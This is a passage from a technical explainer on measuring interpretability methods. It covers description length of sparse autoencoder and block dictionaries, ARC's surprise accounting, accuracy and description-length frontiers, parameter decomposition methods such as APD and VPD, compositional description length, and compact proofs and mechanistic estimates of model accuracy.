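$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac1N L(D).$$

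The terms are the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the coordinates $z$ inside them, the remainder $r$ that the blocks fail to explain, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided among $N$ tokens. The researchers set the tolerated error $\delta$ by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and measuring its performance on practical tasks. The model still classified images well after its activations lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10%.

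Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed to state which directions are active. Stating which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, stating the same 48 of 24,576 directions individually takes about 497 bits. On DINOv3, this saving generally outweighed the bits needed for the extra coordinates, so blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. In the design that showed this most clearly, blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. In another design, the best size was sometimes a single direction, which is an ordinary SAE.

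This result is evidence that SAE latents are too narrow a unit for some concepts. In an older image model, each SAE latent for curves responds to a small range of orientations, while one block covers every orientation. But like an SAE's training objective, the formula doesn't account for what the network does with an activation afterwards, so showing that later layers use the blocks still requires an intervention. Computing the bits requires no human or AI judgement of what a unit means, so it suits automated work. Training the dictionaries to compare takes the most compute, and Fel and colleagues trained 288 of them.

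### Surprise accounting

Bits can also measure how well someone has explained a particular fact about a network, such as its high accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, calls its method *surprise accounting* and describes it in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The basic formula is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

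The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the fact still is to someone who knows those coincidences. The explanation does not have to be a proof. By default, the reader assumes that the parts of the network are unrelated, and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. In its top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and NOT gates flip the values on some of the wires. The bottom half applies seven gates of its own to the same eight inputs. A final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input. Here is how the surprise falls as someone notices more of its structure:

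1. **No explanation.** There are $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs, and each output could have been TRUE or FALSE. The explanation costs nothing and leaves 256 bits, so the total is 256.
2. **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, which leaves $256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. The total is about 107.25.
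3. **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. That is 15 coincidences, for 15 bits, plus the 1 bit for the OR gate. Partner wires therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of $-1$. If their gates are of different types (one AND, one OR), the next pair is also opposed. If the gates are the same, the opposition disappears. Each case is equally likely for someone who hasn't looked at the gates, so the correlation halves at each layer, to $-0.125$ at the final gate. Both inputs to that gate are then FALSE with probability $0.25 \times (1 - 0.125) \approx 0.219$, and the output is TRUE with probability 0.781. That leaves about 91.17 bits, for a total of about 107.17.
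4. **The gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. This is 7 more coincidences, which brings the explanation to 23 bits. "Not (a and b)" means the same as "not a, or not b", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, nothing is left to explain, and the total is 23.

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and saves about 15.08, a net gain of only about 0.08 bits on its own. A search that required a gain of even one bit at each step would have stopped at the OR gate and missed the full explanation. This is a practical difficulty for ARC, which hopes to find explanations of real networks automatically by adjusting the explanations' free parameters to minimize total surprise.

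There is no reason to look for a shorter explanation in this example. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so it has no other structure except by chance. More generally, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is probably no better explanation. Trained networks are harder to explain, and the section on deriving accuracy from structure describes a 40-bit explanation of a small recurrent one.

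### When a lookup table is the best explanation

Under this measure, a lookup table can be an acceptable explanation. Suppose a network gives the correct birthday for each of 1,000 people. Each birthday has 365 possible answers, so explaining the network's success takes about 8,500 bits. Birthdays follow no rule, so no explanation is likely to be much shorter than a list of the people and the dates the network stores for them. ARC considers the lookup table good enough if no explanation has a lower total surprise.

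Suppose a network gives the correct day of the week for 1,000 dates. A table of these answers takes about 2,800 bits. If the network follows a calendar rule, a description of how it does so might fully explain the answers in a few hundred bits, so the table is a poor explanation. Whether a table is acceptable therefore depends on whether a shorter explanation exists, which is hard to rule out in a large network.

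### The simplest model of the data is a different thing

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it measures how well someone has explained the behaviour of a fixed circuit, rather than how briefly the data can be described. In the Boolean example, the data are 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. The shortest model of these data ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If the model has to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "$x_1$ or not $x_1$" is enough. Either model takes only a few bits, but neither explains why the original circuit, with its 15 AND and OR gates, always outputs TRUE.

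This matters for mechanistic claims, as the adding networks P and Q show. The shortest model of both networks' outputs is "it adds three numbers", which doesn't specify which two numbers either network adds first. An agent that searches for the shortest program with the right outputs may therefore find one that works differently from the network. When researchers use description length to choose an SAE, the data are the network's own activations, so the chosen description is at least about the network's internals.

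### Which comparisons survive a change of code

The length of a description depends on the code used to write it, and choosing a code amounts to deciding in advance which hypotheses are likely. Grünwald considers this a minor problem for $L(D \mid H)$, because a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the data leaves only one reasonable code for the data. The choice of code matters more for $L(H)$, because the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another.

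ARC's count of one bit per coincidence assumes that AND and OR gates are equally common and that half the wires carry a NOT gate. If the code assumed NOT gates on three wires in ten, the 15 coincidences would take about 15.5 bits. The pattern of NOT gates would then take more bits than it saves, reversing its lead of 0.08 bits. The full explanation would rise only to about 23.5 bits, not enough to reverse its lead of 84 bits.

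Someone could still cheat by hiding information in the default assumptions. If the default estimator included a table of the circuit's outputs and a switch for using it, the explanation "use the table" would take 1 bit and leave nothing unexplained. Comparing two explanations is therefore meaningful only if they start from the same assumptions, and someone has to check what those assumptions contain.

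A theorem limits how much the choice of code can matter. When descriptions are computer programs, the length of the shortest program for a data set differs between two general-purpose languages by at most a constant $c$, which doesn't depend on the data. If one data set's shortest description is more than $2c$ bits shorter than another's in one language, it is also shorter in the other. But $c$ is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which can be thousands of bits. Grünwald notes that the theorem is of little use for small samples, and no computer program can find the shortest description in every case.

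For some families of statistical models, researchers can avoid choosing a code for each hypothesis. They measure a family's complexity by how many distinguishable hypotheses it contains, which can differ between families with the same number of parameters. Grünwald's example is two formulas from psychology, each with two parameters, that relate a stimulus, such as the intensity of a light, to how strong it seems. When researchers generated data from one formula, the other fitted the data better in 67% of trials because it was more flexible. Counting the units in a decomposition can mislead about its complexity in the same way. The method needs conditions that many models don't meet. Grünwald and Roos describe a more general version in which the researcher still makes a choice, but does so explicitly, by supplying a "luckiness function" that favours some hypotheses over others.

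The choice of code can change which of two SAE dictionaries has the shorter description. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. One dictionary has latents for "animal" and "bird". The other has latents for "animal other than a bird" and "bird", the same arrangement as the absorbed latent for words beginning with S. If the code treats the latents as unrelated, stating which are active takes 1.81 bits for the first dictionary and 1.62 for the second. But birds are always animals, so a better code for the first dictionary covers "bird" only when "animal" is active, and takes 1.50 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this code is always shorter than the one for the absorbed dictionary, although the difference is small when both features are rare.

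The advantage of decomposition A in the two-neuron network is more robust. On inputs with one non-zero entry, its description is shorter than the neurons' however many bits each value takes, because it sends one value and the neurons send two. The advantage disappears only with a code that always sends both values and so can't benefit from sparsity. The direction of Fel and colleagues' result is similarly robust, since structured units gave shorter descriptions at several levels of tolerated error and in three designs. The best block size varied, however, and the differences near the minimum were small, so the researchers trust the direction but not the exact block size.

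The comparison also depends on how much error is tolerated. A decomposition that needs the fewest bits at 20% error may need more than another at 5%. Researchers can avoid choosing one error level by plotting the best accuracy achievable at each number of bits. The next section uses this curve to compare decompositions.

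## Comparing rival decompositions by accuracy and description length

A decomposition's accuracy and description length depend on how many units its dictionary holds and how many are active at a time. Each choice of these settings gives one accuracy at one number of bits, and the *accuracy and description-length frontier* is the curve through the best results. Researchers can draw this curve for any kind of unit, so they can compare kinds of unit without first agreeing on which is right.

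### Drawing the curve

1. Train the decomposition at several settings, such as different numbers of active units.
2. For each setting, run the network on what the units rebuild, measure its accuracy, and count the bits per token that the description takes.
3. Plot the results, and drop any setting that another one beats on both accuracy and bits.
4. Do the same for the rival decomposition on the same plot.

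Suppose, with invented numbers, that decomposition X recovers 62% of performance at 300 bits per token, 80% at 600 and 91% at 1,200, while Y recovers 70%, 82% and 87% at the same lengths. The curves cross between 600 and 1,200 bits, so Y is better for a rough summary and X for a detailed account. If X recovered more performance at every length, it would *dominate* Y, and there would be no reason to choose Y based on accuracy and description length alone.

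*DifFRACT* (2026) plots curves like these for FLUX.1, an image-generation model. At each of six places in the model, it compares three SAEs with three transcoders of the same architecture and training setup. They differ only in that an SAE reconstructs an MLP's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. At the same number of active latents, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or modestly better. The number of active latents is only a proxy for bits, but a reasonable one when the two dictionaries have the same form.

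### What to hold equal

A gap between two curves can come from the comparison and not from the units, so several things have to match:

- **Data.** The ranking of the two-neuron network's decompositions reversed when its two inputs were always equal.
- **Precision.** Rounding strengths to 4 bits instead of 8 takes 260 bits off a description with 65 active latents.
- **Ablation.** The same explanation scored 95% against zeroed activations and 65% against averaged ones.
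- **Dictionary.** Either both totals include it or neither does.

Training effort matters too and is harder to equalise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that published comparisons of SAEs and transcoders disagree. One found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Another found transcoders strictly worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers may tune the training recipe more carefully for their own method, which could produce either result.

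Testing on a network with known units avoids some of this. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), every MLP output is by design a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. The paper compares an SAE and a transcoder with dictionaries of exactly that size, varying the sparsity level and mechanism. The transcoder did better on every metric each time, although the SAE could have represented the true list exactly and had the easier task of rebuilding an output it sees. But the MLP in this network computes its output the same way a transcoder does, so the test may favour transcoders more than a test on an ordinary network would.

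### Paying for the dictionary

Suppose decomposition 1 has a dictionary of $10^9$ bits and then takes 300 bits per token, and decomposition 2 has a dictionary of $10^8$ bits and takes 400 per token. Over $N$ tokens, the totals are equal when

$$10^9 + 300N = 10^8 + 400N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{9\times10^8}{100} = 9 \text{ million}.$$

| Tokens described | Decomposition 1, bits per token | Decomposition 2, bits per token |
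|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,300 | 500 |
| 9 million | 411 | 411 |
| 1 billion | 301 | 400 |

Which decomposition is shorter depends on how much data it has to describe. Someone explaining a model's behaviour on all its training text should choose decomposition 1, and an auditor with a million tokens of suspicious transcripts should choose decomposition 2. Any frontier that includes the dictionary should therefore be reported with the amount of data it covers, because changing that amount can move the point where the curves cross or stop them from crossing.

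Dictionary sizes vary enough for this to matter in practice. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoders have only a few learned values per latent. The smallest decoder for the open model Qwen2.5-3B has 114,688 learned values, compared with 33.6 million for an ordinary one, and its SAE keeps 84% of the ordinary SAE's recovery score. At 8 bits per value, the ordinary decoder adds about 268 bits per token to a description of a million tokens, and the small one adds about 1.

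### From description length to weights

The bits in an SAE's description length describe activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD) so that the bits would describe the weights that produce those activations. APD splits a network's full set of weights $\theta^*$ into components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each the same shape as $\theta^*$.

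A simple code shows where its objective comes from. For an input $x$, let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if the network uses component $c$ and 0 if not. To describe the machinery at work on $x$, a sender names each active component and states its contents. The size of the contents depends on the *rank* of each matrix, which is the number of read-and-write pairs needed to build it. One pair consists of a direction that the matrix reads from its input and a direction that it writes to its output. A matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and rank $r$ therefore takes $r(m+n)$ numbers. At $B$ bits per number, the description takes

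$$L(x) = \sum_c s_c(x)\Big[\log_2 C + B\sum_l r_{c,l}\,(m_l+n_l)\Big]$$

bits, where $l$ runs over the network's weight matrices. Two things shorten it: using fewer components on each input, which Braun and colleagues call *minimality*, and using components of lower rank spread over fewer layers, which they call *simplicity*. Alone, these would favour components that have nothing to do with the network. The third requirement, *faithfulness*, is that the components add up to $\theta^*$.

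The description is shortest when the components match the network's mechanisms. Suppose a network contains two rank-1 mechanisms, each active on a different half of the inputs. With one component per mechanism, the description includes one rank per input. A single component containing both mechanisms has rank 2 and is always active, so the description includes two ranks per input. Splitting each mechanism into two halves that must work together also gives two ranks per input.

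This code includes a description of a component's contents every time the network uses it, whereas a sender transmits an SAE dictionary only once. A complicated component therefore adds many bits with each use, however much data the sender transmits.

Braun and colleagues penalise a smooth substitute for rank, because rank is a whole number and training can't adjust it gradually. They use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keep the top few, and train the network made of those few to match the original output. On three toy networks with known mechanisms, their method, APD, found the mechanisms up to a small error. But every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the method doesn't scale.

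### Five training terms

Bushnaq, whose animal-drawing example illustrated high recovery with the wrong units, then led work on a cheaper version. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each of its 24 weight matrices (all but the token embeddings) into rank-1 *subcomponents*, 38,912 in total. A second network, the causal importance function, reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A $g$ of 0 is a claim that anyone could remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test such claims, the researchers scale each subcomponent by

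$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

When $g$ is 1, $m$ is always 1. When $g$ is 0, whoever chooses $r$ can set the subcomponent to any strength from 0 to 1. The method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Stochastic reconstruction** is the gap between the original output and the output with every $r$ chosen at random.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the same gap when an optimisation routine, the adversary, chooses each $r$ to make it as large as possible.
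- **Importance minimality** adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents and tokens, for some $p>0$, so that few of them count as important on any token.
- **Frequency minimality** charges extra for subcomponents that are important often.
- **The delta penalty** limits the size of whatever remains when the subcomponents are subtracted from the original weights.

The reconstruction terms measure accuracy, the minimality terms approximate length, and the weights on these terms determine where the decomposition falls on the frontier between the two. Frequency minimality is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one rank-1 matrix. It multiplies each use of a subcomponent by $\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of times that subcomponent is used in the batch. One subcomponent used on 16 tokens gets a penalty of $16\log_2 17 \approx 65$, while two subcomponents used on 8 tokens each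 get a total penalty of $2 \times 8\log_2 9 \approx 51$. Importance minimality alone would give a penalty of 16 in both cases.

The remainder resembles the error terms in circuit tracing, but VPD fixes the remainder's $g$ at 0. The adversary can remove any amount of the remainder, so the decomposition gets no credit for computation left in it.

### Why removing everything at once is too easy a test

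A decomposition can recover the output when a test removes all its unimportant components together, and still be a lookup table. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2, with data consisting of the inputs 1, 2 and 3, can be split into four components. Three have weight 2, one for each input, and each is important only on its own input. The fourth has weight $-4$ and is never important. The weights sum to $2+2+2-4=2$, as faithfulness requires, and each input gets the right output from its one important component. But if the component for input 2 is also on for input 1, the output is 4 instead of 2.

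Bushnaq and colleagues give the general form of this counterexample, which assigns a made-up component to every data point. Requiring the output to stay correct no matter which unimportant components are removed rules out the counterexample. The requirement also lets researchers merge explanations. If one set of components explains one input and a second set explains another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

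Ablating random combinations of subcomponents tests this less severely than ablating chosen ones. Suppose 600 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, and setting each to a random strength typically shifts it by about 0.07. An adversary can shift it by 3 by removing only the ones that push it up. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without an adversary, one introduced later could find ablations that made the output worse than random.

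The example also shows how an adversary can be too strict. In a network with superposition, each mechanism not in use on an input adds a little noise, and an adversary could make this noise add up even if the decomposition were correct. In their evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of ablation strengths for a whole batch of passages, so that it finds systematic faults more easily than quirks of a single passage. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people would realistically perform.

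### What the decomposition achieves

About 10,000 subcomponents were important on more than a negligible share of the data, and an average of 205 had non-zero importance on each token. The table gives the model's loss when only some subcomponents run, and the fraction of its training the model had completed when it first reached that loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
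| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with non-zero importance, in full | 2.94 | 12% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% that OpenAI's SAE reached on GPT-4, and note that VPD replaces the whole model rather than one layer. The 27% is generous because unimportant subcomponents run at half strength on average in that test. The 12% is a fairer measure of what the explained parts do alone. The comparison is rough in any case because the two models differ so much in size.

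The results against the adversary depend on how many steps it searches. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Uniform guessing would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. With enough steps, the adversary can still exceed that by changing only parts that the decomposition labels unimportant.

One case study shows how much the choice of test changes the length of an explanation. The model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". A graph of 14 subcomponents makes the right prediction when all the others are removed, but it fails completely when the adversary sets the others. For a similar prediction after "< u", the graph that the researchers pruned against the adversary had 162 subcomponents. A frontier based on removing everything else at once would favour an explanation like the 14-subcomponent one, which highlights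 some core pathways but leaves out most of the computation.

### Parameter components against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders or VPD subcomponents, and plotted frontiers of the rise in loss against sparsity. Because a unit means something different in each method, they measured sparsity in three ways: active units per module, active units per MLP reconstruction, and the total number of parameters in the active units. VPD's frontier dominated the others under all three measures.

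That result partly reflects the methods' different training objectives. VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match activations layer by layer. When the researchers trained and tested every method on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer dominated. Its remaining advantage was that it held up better under objectives it hadn't been trained on.

There is better evidence that the two methods differ in how many components they use as the dictionary grows. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time it used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A larger transcoder dictionary can split one unit into several narrower ones, as in the lookup table, but VPD's ablations penalise this splitting.

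Results on larger models are much less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained VPD and a method of their own on one weight matrix in each of three language models, aiming for 32 active components per token. To test whether a component was coherent, they showed a language model four passages on which it fires and one that belongs to another component, and asked the model to pick the odd one out, which guessing would do 20% of the time. They also removed components from the weights to change a chosen feature, and compared how well this targeted the feature with how well removing random components did.

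| Method | GPT-2 small, odd one out | Gemma-2-2B, odd one out | Qwen3-8B, odd one out | Qwen3-8B, edit relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% | 2.5 |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% | 0.9 |

Cao and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, and they trained VPD on a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. But Cao and colleagues also tried counting a component as active only above a minimum importance, which had improved VPD's scores on the small model. VPD still stayed near chance on the larger models. So far, its good results come from one small model.

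Their paper also makes a helpful connection between the two kinds of unit. A transcoder trained on the input and output of one weight matrix and a parameter decomposition of that matrix both compute

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c,$$

where component $c$ reads direction $v_c$, writes direction $u_c$, and is on or off according to $g_c$. In both cases, a description consists of pairs of vectors plus a list of which pairs are on, so the same code can price both.

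### Counting the wiring

The codes so far price a list of parts but not the connections between them. A reader who knows which 205 subcomponents are active still doesn't know how they work together. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that includes the connections. They represent a model as a diagram $D$ of boxes joined by wires, where each box $f$ stands for a function $[\![f]\!]$, and define the *compositional description length* as

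$$L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!]) + L(I).$$

The description length is the sum of the bits needed to specify the diagram, the function in each box, and the interpretation $I$, which translates the functions into terms that people understand. This sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, because a reader can reconstruct the whole model from the diagram and the functions, then use $I$ to produce the explanation.

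Gauderis and colleagues choose a maximum error and look for the shortest description that stays within it, which gives one point on the frontier between accuracy and description length. They require every component to be accurate, not only the final output.

They report no experiments on trained networks. Their worked example is a classifier with 64 inputs that identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits per parameter and 16 bits per box or wire:

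| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate heads, with the colour head also reading the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate heads, with the colour head reading only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest and the easiest to understand, since someone can study colour without studying animals. The example shows how the measure works, but it uses a model whose simple structure was already known.

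### How far the units can now be compared

The comparison is sound when the units describe the same activations, as in Fel and colleagues' comparison of SAE latents with blocks. SAEs and transcoders can be compared on accuracy if both produce an MLP's output, but their description lengths depend on what the reader already has. A reader who has the MLP's input and the transcoder can compute which latents are active and how strongly. The transcoder, unlike an SAE, could therefore need no bits per token, and its whole description length would come from its dictionary.

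The same problem is more severe for parameter components. Naming 205 of 9,972 subcomponents takes about 1,440 bits per token. A sender could avoid that by transmitting the causal importance function once. But by the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, that function has about 540 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the weights it helps to explain. At 8 bits per parameter, transmitting the function takes fewer bits than naming the subcomponents after about 3 million tokens. Their published frontiers include neither the bits for naming subcomponents nor the bits for transmitting the function.

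Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short list of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a component is. We can therefore use frontiers to identify a decomposition that does worse under every reasonable count. We can't yet use them to rank an SAE, a transcoder and a parameter decomposition whose curves lie close together, because the order could change with the objective or with what the description length includes.

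### Hand-picked codes, rare behaviour and unreadable units

The number of bits a code assigns to each parameter, box and connection can change which decomposition has the shortest description. In the animal classifier, the third version is shorter than the second whatever these numbers are, because it has fewer parameters and fewer connections. But if each box or connection took more than about 75 bits, the single matrix would be the shortest of all. Reporting several codes, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their three counts, shows which rankings depend on these numbers. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people find easier to understand, such as sparse ones. Shortening the description under such a code is guaranteed to improve the explanation only if the code really does rank structures by how hard they are for people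 to understand. A code that favours sparse units also assumes part of the feature ontology that the frontier was supposed to test.

Rare behaviour barely affects the accuracy or the description length on a curve, just as it barely affects a recovery score. Naming a subcomponent that matters on one token in 100,000 takes about 13 bits when it is active, which adds only 0.0001 bits per token. An adversary doesn't solve this, because it chooses the ablations and not the inputs. The adversarial evaluation used 128 passages of 512 tokens, so an event this rare had about an even chance of never occurring in it. Researchers who know what the rare inputs look like can draw a separate frontier for them, or decompose the model on a chosen subset of data, as Bushnaq and colleagues propose, but neither approach helps with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

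A short description may also be unreadable. Compositional description length includes a term for the bits needed to explain the parts to a person, so the step from 1,824 to 1,744 bits is worthwhile only if the new parts take at most 80 more bits to explain. But no one knows how to count those bits. Gauderis and colleagues rely on a conjecture that the regularities behind a capable model's most important behaviour are understandable to people. VPD's near-chance scores on the larger models are a reason not to assume this, since its training terms reward short descriptions on those models too.

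Readability therefore needs its own measurement alongside the curve. Picking the odd one out tests only when a unit fires, whereas editing the unit tests what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons.

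## Deriving a model's accuracy from its structure

A correct explanation of a model should reduce the computation needed to work out how accurate the model is. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but is usually impossible, and testing a random sample gives an estimate. Someone who knows how the model computes its answers should be able to get equally good results with less computation than either method, because they can skip the cases their knowledge already covers. Researchers can count the arithmetic operations this saves, and the count doesn't depend on which units the explanation uses.

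### Proofs about a model that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to formal proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could test them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

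Analysis of the weights showed that the head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output barely matter.

Each proof consists of a calculation and an argument. The calculation takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any model of this type, the number is never higher than the model's accuracy. The interpretation only guides the design of the calculation, so a wrong one makes the number too low to be useful but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person or machine that proposed the interpretation.

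The length of a proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Its *tightness* is the proven accuracy divided by the real accuracy. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure the compression.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. The longest, *brute force*, runs the model on every input and uses no interpretation. The next, the *cubic* proof, takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 12, 3, 40, 25 if it is right on every sequence that has 40 as its maximum, ends in 25 and contains at most one other value, taken from the input. The proof therefore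 checks combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, and assumes the worst possible order for each.

Sub-cubic proofs don't use enough computation to check every combination of three numbers, so they bound parts of the calculation separately and add the worst cases. This can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose a score has two parts. The first is 0 when the largest number is small and 10 when it is large, and the second is 10 when the largest number is small and 0 when it is large. The total is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0. The researchers avoid some of this loss by averaging one part for each value of the number both parts depend on, then moving that average into the other part before taking the worst cases. In this example, that recovers the full 10.

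The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to one main pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |

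The last column estimates how much of the model's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained and has to look up. Brute force looks up 64 output scores for each of the $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values in total. Across the strategies, proofs that leave fewer values unexplained tend to be shorter. The researchers conclude that short proofs seem to require and provide mechanistic understanding.

The proofs in the third and fourth rows use the same amount of interpretation and about the same number of operations, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. A loose bound can therefore come from clumsy mathematics as well as from a poor interpretation, so it is weak evidence against an explanation. A short proof with a tight bound is much stronger evidence for one.

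### Faithful interpretations and worst-case errors

To test whether better interpretations give better bounds, the researchers compared proofs of the same length across models. Some proofs treat the head's preference for larger numbers as a single pattern and everything else in the attention weights as error. On average, this pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the ratio varied between models. Bounds were tighter in models where the pattern was more dominant and the simplification therefore more faithful. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from copies of one very simple network.

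Error terms are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. A proof has to assume that whatever is left unexplained takes the most harmful values possible, much as parameter decomposition uses an adversary to choose how subcomponents are ablated. The model's attention scores come from a product of three matrices, and simplifying that product to one pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

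The problem is likely to get worse with depth. Suppose each layer could double an error pointing in the worst direction. After ten layers, a proof would have to allow for an error about 1,000 times larger, even if real errors point in random directions and hardly grow. A proof can rule out this worst case only if it explains why the errors don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

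They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, and they learned nothing new about the models from their proofs. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, the group behind surprise accounting, funded the work and has pursued such estimates.

### Estimates that have to compete with sampling

ARC calls its alternative a *mechanistic estimate*, a figure for a model's accuracy deduced from the model's structure. If a model chooses between ten numbers, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

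ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a mechanistic estimate assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones only if there is a structural reason to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network for which simple reasoning suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, on the assumption that the other inputs are similar. A mechanistic estimator can count only those 100 inputs as 1, so with $n$-bit inputs it returns $100/2^n$ unless it finds a structural reason for the pattern. This is very conservative, but it suits an auditor who worries that a model behaves well only on the inputs people test. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview from 2026, applies the same rule to the model's parts, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples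 is no reason to assume that they are correlated on other inputs.

ARC judges an estimate by comparing its squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of compute. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples, $N$. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least that close using no more compute than 10,000 runs of the model.

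The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. For every network architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters a short explanation $\pi$, such that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

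The estimator must be mechanistic and take no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the model. The right-hand side is the error from sampling with that many runs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of parameters, and humans don't have to be able to read it.

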